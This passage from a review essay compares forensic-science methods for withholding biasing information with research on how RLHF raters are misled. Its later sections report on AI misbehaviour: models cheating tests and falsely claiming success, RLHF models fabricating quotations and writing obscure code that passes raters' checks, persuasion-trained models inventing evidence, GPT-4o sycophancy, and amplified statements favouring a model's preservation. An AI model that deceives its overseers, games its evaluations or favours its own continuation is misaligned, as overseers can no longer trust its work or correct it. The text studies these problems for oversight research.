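The usual way to withhold irrelevant information is to appoint a case manager. *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes a laboratory in which managers know the whole case and analysts receive only what they need for each task. Krane and colleagues combined this with sequential unmasking. Their case manager also chooses what to test and how, because the material a stain is on can determine how to extract the DNA. However, a manager who talks to analysts can accidentally reveal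 information, and Krane and colleagues thought laboratories might eventually need a formal barrier between the two jobs.

The manager also needs a way to decide what is relevant. William Thompson, a criminologist who signed both letters, sets out a test in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023). Let E be what the examiner observes in the two items, H the hypothesis that they come from the same source, and A the hypothesis that they come from different sources. A piece of contextual information, CI, is task-irrelevant if

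p(E | H, CI) = p(E | H) and p(E | A, CI) = p(E | A)

Information is irrelevant if it makes no difference to how likely the observations are under either hypothesis. A confession is irrelevant by this test, because two prints from the same finger will look alike whether or not the suspect has confessed. The fact that a print came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve may have distorted it. It is also relevant that the police collected a suspect's shoe six months after the crime, because the sole will have worn down. Examiners are tempted to use a confession because it does make it more likely that the suspect left the print.

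Some information fits neither category well. Dror and colleagues give the example of a handwritten note or voice recording whose words reveal something about the crime. The examiner has to study the trace, which itself contains the biasing information.

### Putting a whole case file in order

Under LSU, an examiner looks at the trace before the reference sample, but many forensic tasks don't involve such a pair. A pathologist may have a body, a medical history and a police report. In 2021, Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published LSU-E, an expanded version for any forensic decision. It orders information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes someone towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Information that is less biasing, more objective and more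 relevant comes first.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings of up to 5 in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. The worksheet rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance, so a low rating is a reason to place an item earlier in the order. The table gives their ratings for five items in a fingerprint case, and the last column applies the LSU-E rules to those ratings.

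| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the examiner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | First |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | After recording an analysis of the trace |
| Computer's ranking of candidates | 4 | 4 | 3 | After the comparison, if at all |
| Another examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Never |

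The ratings don't produce this order automatically. The confession is rated less subjective than the suspect's print, but the examiner needs the print and doesn't need the confession. The numbers also look more precise than they are. A verified alibi gets a 4 for biasing power, but the only experiment listed in support is Dror and Charlton's, which is very weak evidence of bias on its own.

Experts can also apply the criteria to the same file and disagree. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's allegation of sexual abuse, given a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. The researchers thought LSU-E favoured the video, then the transcript, then the suspect's statement. Sixteen psychologists chose that order, but 24 put the transcript first. Some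 who started with the video called it the most accurate record. Others avoided starting with it because the child's visible emotions might sway them. The first reason concerns objectivity and the second biasing power, which are both LSU-E criteria.

Agreement should be easier on narrower tasks. In *Operation Makalu air crash*, Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal (2022) apply the criteria to identifying crash victims by their teeth. They propose that the examiner look at a photograph of the teeth before a dental chart, and read about fillings and crowns before any history of gum disease.

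Misjudging which facts are relevant can do real harm. Freeman and Strömmer's *Letter to the Editor* (2021) discusses the autopsy of George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the video of the restraint beforehand. The autopsy found heart disease and fentanyl, but no obvious injury to the airway. Freeman and Strömmer argue that an autopsy after a sudden death in custody should start with the circumstances of the death. Thompson's test also makes those circumstances relevant, because what a pathologist should expect to find depends on how the person was held. Freeman and Strömmer would look for biasing facts by imagining the same events with different people, such as a large man kneeling on the neck of a slight woman in handcuffs. If the conclusion changes, something irrelevant has influenced it.

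### Tests of the procedure

There is little direct evidence that LSU or LSU-E improves decisions. In 2022, Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote that discussion of both had so far been conceptual and that laboratories had to work out for themselves how to apply them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) recommends LSU-E for psychiatric evaluations, but it also cites a review that found many studies of bias in that field and few that described an effective remedy.

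Two recent experiments tested the order of information directly, and both had disappointing results. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, most of whom had no experience of such work, to judge whether a fictional man convicted of rape would reoffend. Participants filled in a standard risk scale using facts such as his age and criminal record. They then learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, and said whether their own assessment would be lower, higher or the same. One group received only the facts needed for the scale. A second also read irrelevant details, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, before filling it in. A third read those details after filling it in but before giving their own assessment.

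| Group | Departed from the scale's result | Filled in the scale correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant details | 48% | 81% |
| Irrelevant details before the scale | 76% | 68% |
| Irrelevant details after the scale | 72% | 77% |

Almost all the departures were towards higher risk. The irrelevant details clearly influenced people, and delaying them made hardly any difference. The data favoured "no benefit from sequencing" over "some benefit" by about 7.5 to 1, though this fell to 2.75 to 1 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had filled in the scale incorrectly.

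The right-hand column is more encouraging. People who had not yet read the irrelevant details filled in the scale correctly 79% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. But the experiment was not designed to test this, and people with more text to read may simply have made more mistakes. If the effect is real, sequencing protected the step that people completed before they saw the details, but not the verdict they gave afterwards.

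In the other experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four standard criteria and then judged its overall credibility. They received contextual information before the scoring, after it or not at all. The information strongly biased the final judgment, and delaying it until after the scoring did not reduce that bias. The scores were unaffected even when participants saw the information first, so there was no bias in them for sequencing to prevent.

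Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant details in the risk experiment altogether. The group that never saw them did do much better. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often use irrelevant information in practice. They accept that they tested only one part of LSU-E, and only on laypeople. Their participants could also override the scale, whereas LSU limits how far an examiner can depart from the first analysis. The experiments therefore don't count strongly against LSU, but they suggest that the order of information gives little protection if people can form a fresh opinion at the end.

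The 2009 exchange of letters about sequential unmasking describes two older experiments that, unlike these two, involved comparing a trace with a reference sample. In 1984, a researcher named Miller gave three forged cheques to 12 people who had trained as document examiners. Six read suggestive information about the case and received handwriting from one suspect. Four of the six wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, one was undecided and one correctly cleared him. The other six read no case information and received handwriting from three suspects, and each of them correctly cleared all three. The difference is striking for such a small group, but the lack of case information, the extra suspects or both could explain it. Since none of the suspects was guilty, examiners who had merely become more reluctant to declare a match would also have scored perfectly.

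The second study gives less support to sequential unmasking, which is meant to stop the known print from influencing the analysis of the crime-scene print. In 2007, Schiffer and Champod had 48 forensic science students analyse fingerprints from crime scenes. Neither information about the case nor access to the known print affected the students' observations. However, Dror and colleagues cite FBI research that found an erroneous identification in which the examiner had substantially revised the analysis of the crime-scene print after seeing the known print.

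None of this shows that LSU makes trained examiners more accurate at comparing fingerprints or DNA. The case for LSU depends on evidence that the bias exists and on the reasonable argument that information can't influence a judgment an examiner has already recorded.

### Whether context makes verdicts more accurate

Some researchers doubt that blinding examiners is desirable. In a 2020 review, Curley and colleagues wrote that irrelevant context "may even promote accurate decision-making". If most suspects are guilty, an examiner who leans towards a match when the other evidence is incriminating will usually be right.

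Thompson accepts that this can happen, but argues that it may still make courts less accurate. He models the decisions of fingerprint examiners in a large test with two overlapping bell curves of perceived similarity, one for pairs of prints from different fingers (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and one for pairs from the same finger (mean 3.52, standard deviation 1.54). In the test, examiners declared an identification when the similarity was above about 2.97 and an exclusion when it was below about 1.21, and called anything in between inconclusive.

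The value of an identification as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the share of same-finger pairs that examiners identify divided by the share of different-finger pairs that they identify. At a threshold of 2.97, the ratio is about 500. If knowing about a confession lowers the threshold to 2.75, the ratio falls to about 250, and at 2.00 it is only about 39. The ratio falls because false identifications, which are very rare at the original threshold, multiply quickly, while correct ones were already common. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, an identification is wrong about once in 500 times at the original threshold and about once in 40 at 2.00, but the jury hears it called an "identification" in both cases.

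Thompson then adds a simplified court. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect, and convicts half the time if the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint result is inconclusive.

| Identification threshold | Exclusion threshold | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted |
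|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.6% |
| 2.50 | 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.5% |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.3% |

With lower thresholds, the court convicts more guilty people, but the risk to an innocent person rises much faster. Most of this increase comes from inconclusive results rather than false identifications. Thompson lowers both thresholds together, so the examiner also clears fewer innocent people, and the court convicts some of those whose results are now inconclusive. If the exclusion threshold stays at 1.25 and only the identification threshold falls to 2.00, the court in the model convicts about 1.9% of innocent people instead of 6.3%. Lowering both makes sense because an examiner who believes a suspect is guilty may well become slower to clear him, but the size of the harm depends heavily on how courts treat inconclusive results.

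The model also gives the defenders of context some support. Thompson scores each correct verdict as +1, each wrongful acquittal as −1 and each wrongful conviction as −10. When only 10% of suspects are guilty, lowering the thresholds from the top row of the table to the bottom one cuts the total score from 77 to 33. When 90% are guilty, the same change raises it from 31 to 47. Thompson replies that examiners are badly placed to judge how strong a case is, because they get most of their information from police and prosecutors. Thompson also argues that weighing the whole case isn't their job, that the innocent bear the extra risk, and that an examiner who adjusts the threshold anyway should at least say so.

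*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) treats Thompson's analysis as a refutation of "errant forensic logic". That goes too far, because the model supports lower thresholds when most suspects are guilty, and Thompson does not claim that its error rates match those of any real court. The analysis does give a good reason to keep confessions away from fingerprint examiners, which is that the court needs independent evidence, even though an examiner who knows less may be wrong more often.

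Even without context, examiners would still differ in how much evidence they need to make an identification. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, tested 56 working examiners on borderline pairs of prints. Those who reported more stress, or a stronger dislike of leaving questions open, made more identifications. Because all the pairs were selected from true matches, the study can't show whether these examiners would also make more false identifications.

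### Cost and resistance

Practitioners objected to sequential unmasking soon after the 2008 letter. The biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence how an analyst reads a sample, but pointed out that nobody knew how often it did. He added that laboratories that adopted the procedure would be unable to tell whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, noted that much of the evidence for bias came from students. He warned that a remedy introduced too early could cause worse problems than it solved.

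Ostrum also argued that the bias in Dror and Charlton's experiment mostly led examiners away from matches. They abandoned five of 24 earlier matches but only one of 24 earlier exclusions, which suggests that context is more likely to make examiners miss a guilty person than accuse an innocent one. Krane and colleagues replied that in real casework the pressure is usually toward a match, and cited a study of four laboratories in which more than 90% of results linked a suspect to the crime scene or the victim. They also argued that even one false identification in 48 decisions would justify precautions. That figure depends on one decision by one examiner, which could have reflected ordinary inconsistency rather than bias.

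Krane and colleagues claimed that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost", but gave no figures. This is plausible for the basic step, since an analyst who has to interpret both samples anyway can interpret the trace first. It is less plausible for the full system, because a case manager is another qualified person who has to read every file, and LSU adds confidence ratings and sometimes extra reviewers. Sorting the evidence can also take a long time. Otgaar and colleagues note that when police have interviewed a suspect repeatedly for hours, an expert may not have the time or money to watch the recordings first.

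Krane and colleagues thought it wrong to wait for proof. Criminal courts require guilt beyond reasonable doubt, they reasoned, so those who deny the bias should have to show that it is absent. They advised, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." That is sensible when it only means a cheap change of order, but a laboratory deciding whether to pay for case managers has more reason to share Wells's concern about measuring the benefit. It could slip test samples with known answers into examiners' ordinary work and compare error rates before and after introducing LSU. Albright and colleagues report that the Houston Forensic Science Center, one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States, already uses such samples to check its examiners' accuracy. But the samples have to pass for real evidence, which Houston's director, Peter Stout, says is difficult because real evidence is so often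 decayed, smelly and sticky.

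## How training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Sequential unmasking assumes that the evidence stays the same whoever looks at it. The print on the Madrid bag did not change to look more like Mayfield's after the FBI accepted it as his. RLHF, however, does change a model's answers in response to raters' judgments, making the kinds they accept more common and the kinds they reject rarer. If raters accept a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more common, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

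### Which mistakes survive training

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Eighty of these contain an obvious mistake, which raters miss 10% of the time, and 20 contain a subtle one, which raters miss 80% of the time. Raters then accept 8 answers with obvious mistakes and 16 with subtle ones, a false positive rate of 24%. Training penalises the mistakes that raters catch, which are mostly the obvious ones. If the model learns to correctly answer 60 of the 80 questions where it made obvious mistakes, 40 wrong answers remain and raters accept 18 of them. The false positive rate has risen to 45%, even though the model has improved and raters accept fewer wrong answers.

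The model could also win approval by hiding its mistakes. If it turns those 60 obvious mistakes into subtle ones, 100 answers are still wrong, but raters now accept 66 of them. Assuming raters accept every right answer, approval rises from 92.4% to 97.8% if the model learns the answers, and to 96.6% if it hides its mistakes. A developer who tracks only approval would struggle to tell the two apart.

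In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. Training on human feedback optimises the research to look right to human judges, so the remaining errors will be the kind people don't spot. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers could combine such research into a reassuring but false assessment of whether the next model is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Their argument applies to tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, since the same training mostly removes mistakes where people can check answers reliably.

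Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers miss because no person would make them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.

The argument is mostly theoretical, though Bowkis and colleagues cite recent models that try to pass off bad work as good. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. To find out whether training makes errors harder to catch, researchers would need to measure how often people accept wrong answers before and after training.

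### False positives before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this in two small models of about seven billion parameters each. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, R\*, records whether an answer is right. The human reward, R^human, records whether a rater with limited time accepts it. The training reward, R^train, is an automatic substitute for the rater and the only reward that training optimises directly. They predicted that raising R^train would also raise R^human, because the substitute shares the raters' weaknesses, but would raise R\* little.

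One model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as R^train. One was fitted to people's earlier ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they based R^train on how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so R^train rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This rule's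 correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

The raters were reasonably well qualified. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Raters had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for any other verdict. For programs, the pay ranged from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident correct one.

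| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All verdicts mistaken, before and after RLHF | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | 14.3 points |

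Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that rate is not just a result of easy mistakes disappearing, as in the first half of the example above. In the reading task, which offered two answers, the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument.

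Raters' sensitivity had fallen, so greater leniency alone does not explain their errors either. Roughly half of the reading answers were right, and with that mix, anyone with some ability to tell right from wrong will be mistaken less than half the time, however high or low their criterion. With the reward based on ratings of arguments, raters were mistaken 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than tossing a coin.

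Lack of effort doesn't explain why raters made more mistakes after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after it. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people can't account for the result either, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after training.

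Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. This blinding removed a piece of what forensic scientists call task-irrelevant information, but it did not protect raters, because the persuasion was in the argument or program they had been asked to judge.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

The reading model also invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and after RLHF it was more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, the model supported the wrong answer with apparent quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. These are harder to catch because a rater who looks them up will find them.

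Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting answer B, which raters noticed immediately. After training, the arguments supported one answer throughout, and their reasoning errors were less obvious.

Raters wrote three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them, although the model had never seen the tests. In one case, the model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests before training and only 26.8% after, but raters rejected the earlier program and accepted the later one. The earlier program was divided into clearly labelled parts, so raters could see where it went wrong. The later one had such tangled loops and conditions that raters had to rely on their own tests, all of which it passed. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters usually look for first,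 such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then trained the models on true correctness instead, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased far less than before. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, because training had not rewarded good explanations, and many raters chose "unsure". This control suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

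An automatic detector that used a model's internal activity did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead raters without anyone intending it. Other researchers had built a similar detector that spotted flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model with almost perfect accuracy.

### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that during training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, 86 to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Since the model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, and the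 reward model could not have recognised it, making a more convincing argument was almost the only way to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to shortened passages and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check a long text either, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

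The criticism is convincing but limited. An experiment in which the model can't find the right answer gives no good estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is still informative about cases where neither the model nor the judge can establish the truth, which scalable oversight is supposed to handle. The programming result is also harder to dismiss, because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues point out that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun that task.

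They didn't repeat the human study either. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested how often people would accept those answers. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, as in the example at the start of this section.

Raters also had only three minutes with each passage, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. They had to use the model's argument to decide where to look, so the experiment mostly measures how raters do when they don't have time to read the evidence themselves. Much commercial rating work is like this, but a developer could change that by paying for more time.

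### Training a model to persuade

In later experiments with other models, training on approval or persuasion also produced more misleading text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

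In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models purely to change a listener's mind. They used more than 1,200 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and was supposed to argue only from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from the change in that likelihood.

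With a sceptical juror who started at a 10% chance of conviction, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The habit carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks the models had not trained on. The tactics most strongly associated with success included invention, misrepresentation and pressure to change one's belief, but also logical argument. A reward based only on the verdict does not distinguish between these tactics, so training can favour whichever is easiest to learn.

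When Wei and colleagues asked a fixed version of the model to identify invented claims, it recognised those from later in training more easily. The juror, an AI, apparently did not penalise crude inventions, so the prosecutor had no need to disguise them. Training favours whatever the particular judge accepts, and a person may accept quite different things. The later versions of the model were also worse at recognising inventions, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate deception. Training the models to detect inventions did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, examples of honest persuasion and penalties for dishonest tactics.

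### How far conversation moves people

Experiments usually measure how strongly people agree with a claim before and after talking to a model. A typical change is around ten percentage points, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiments found much larger effects on questions with a right answer.

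In the first of these, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned the model an answer to defend in each discussion. On the last question, it always argued against the student's answer, and it won 79% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. It won 82% of the time with wrong answers and 76% with right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Students got this last question right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards. Across all five questions, the conversations lasted just over a minute on average.

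These figures show how persuasive a model can be in close to the worst case. Jones and colleagues chose the last question from those each student was least sure about, and the model had instructions to persuade. Raters more often read answers from a model that has no such instructions, and the figures don't measure how persuasive those answers are.

They also found that students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely less on a model that was always wrong. Without that feedback, a model that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right did no better. Raters of difficult answers usually get no such feedback, because a developer who had the correct answers would hardly need the ratings. Even the students who got feedback could not tell why the model was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it was making honest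 mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. In a group of 84, 44 barely changed their opinion, while the other 40 shifted substantially early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. If raters behave similarly, some of those who judge a persuasive answer immediately after reading it may do so when its influence is strongest. These experiments did not test whether a delay would improve ratings.

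A model can persuade people without a sophisticated understanding of them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues asked people and OpenAI's o3 model to persuade a listener to choose one of three policies by deciding which facts to reveal. When the listener was a strictly rational program and o3 had to find out the program's information and preferences, o3 did no better than chance. With human listeners, o3 did better than human persuaders, and the advantage was statistically significant when the researchers told the persuaders in advance what the listener knew and valued.

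### Rating answers to one's own questions

People often reveal what they know and value in their prompts. Someone might ask a chatbot, "Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, isn't she?" The model can detect the user's mistake from the question, and an answer that agrees with it will probably please the user and earn a thumbs-up.

An independent rater would also see the mistaken belief but would have no personal stake in it. Praise for somebody else's business plan is less flattering than praise for one's own. The person who wrote the question may also be poorly placed to judge the answer because people often ask about things they don't know. And users rate the answer straight away, before they have acted on the advice and seen how it turns out. Independent raters would reduce the bias that comes from having a personal stake but would not remove errors that most people share,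 like the one about Linda.

Independent evaluators also seem to favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human preference data collected by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for predicted preferences sometimes made models less truthful. The tendency to agree with users and flatter them is called sycophancy. The analysis fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues, described earlier, that reward models often score agreement with a mistake above a correction. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

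On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that exposed many ChatGPT users to sycophancy. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

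OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The model's memory of past conversations may also have increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

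The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". If users' approval of flattery helped to cause the problem, asking more users whether they approved was unlikely to reveal it. The expert testers were better placed to notice because they were judging the model's behaviour in general.

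OpenAI's account is candid, but it is an early assessment by the company responsible and includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. It is good evidence that a flattering model can pass tests based on approval, but weaker evidence of what made the model flattering. Chandna and colleagues also warn against treating user feedback like the judgments of paid raters. They accept that optimising for users' approval has produced misleading models in practice, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment is much of a guide to how often paid rating does the same.

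### When the raters are right

Training can also go wrong when raters make no mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a comparison records which answer is better but not why. The model being trained writes the answers, and if its better ones happen to share an unwanted feature, raters will keep choosing that feature along with the quality. The reward model will then learn to score both highly.

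They demonstrated this by building a model with such a link. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse one that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the top- and bottom-ranked answers became a training pair. In 41% of the pairs, the chosen answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures of 36% and 1.3%.

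When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers with otherwise similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model fitted to its rankings gave the version with "AI" the higher score 77% of the time. On average, that version scored 0.61 higher. With the illustrative penalty of 0.1 from the first section, this difference multiplies the odds of mentioning AI by e^6.1, or about 450. That would raise the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 99%, and in the experiment it rose from 19% to practically all of them. Just generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score raised the share from 20% to 60%.

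The same method of choosing among several answers amplified nine more worrying features, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements favouring the model's preservation. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the feature and quality, the amplification stopped.

Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often one arises by accident or whether a model could create one for its own purposes. It does show that protecting raters' judgment isn't enough, because a rater who saw no labels, had plenty of time and correctly picked the better answer every time would still have produced this training data. They suggest looking for a pattern of good answers with the feature and poor ones without it. Removing the pattern's effects is harder. They tried specialised reward models and repeated rounds of RLHF, but neither fully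 solved the problem without making the answers worse.

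## Hiding who wrote the answer

The author's name is the easiest piece of task-irrelevant information to remove from a rater's screen. How much this helps the rater depends on what the label would have shown and what else is on the screen.

### What a label did to 505 readers

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 American adults to read 32 short comments on news stories and rate the logic of each from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that people in Nepal should stay afraid of snakes because that fear had long saved lives. Before starting, four of the five groups read a sentence about the comments' source, such as "All comments are written by a human," and the fifth group read nothing about it.

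| What readers learned about the author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The human label raised the ratings of bad arguments but not good ones, so it seems to have made readers less sensitive to the difference between good and bad reasoning. A general preference for human work should have raised both. Readers who saw either label that put a human first also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They were as confident as the other labelled groups, so giving less weight to unsure raters would not have helped.

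Accurate labels were no safer. People had written all the comments with help from an AI, but the group that saw the accurate label, "human with AI assistance", did nearly the worst.

Readers with no label were about as strict as those who believed an AI had written everything, and the gap between 2.53 and 2.40 could easily be due to chance. This is slightly surprising, since most people would presumably assume that a person wrote a news comment unless told otherwise. Readers were more lenient when they were explicitly told that a person was the author.

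Most RLHF comparisons are between two answers from the same model, and the raters know that they are judging an AI. If Nahar and colleagues' result carries over, removing an "AI-generated" label from both answers would change very little. Hiding the source should matter more when raters compare answers that would carry different labels, such as a model's and an expert's, a new version's and the old one's, or those of two companies' products. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because each reader saw the same label on all 32 comments.

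Nahar and colleagues advise against simply removing labels from public websites, partly because participants ranked "no source disclosure" as their least preferred option. That objection is weaker for paid raters, whose job is to judge the answers.

### When the labels differ

Other experiments have shown each participant different labels. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people without medical training 12 answers to health questions, labelled as human or AI work, sometimes falsely. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. This effect is far smaller than the one Nahar and colleagues found, which is a reason to replicate their result before relying on its size. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the label when an answer was labelled human and more at the text when it was labelled AI. The study had no unlabelled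 group, so it doesn't show whether the human label raised trust or the AI label lowered it.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did include one. They took 30 of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retell a trivial incident on a bus in different styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose the version that better fitted the style.

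| Labels on the two versions | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
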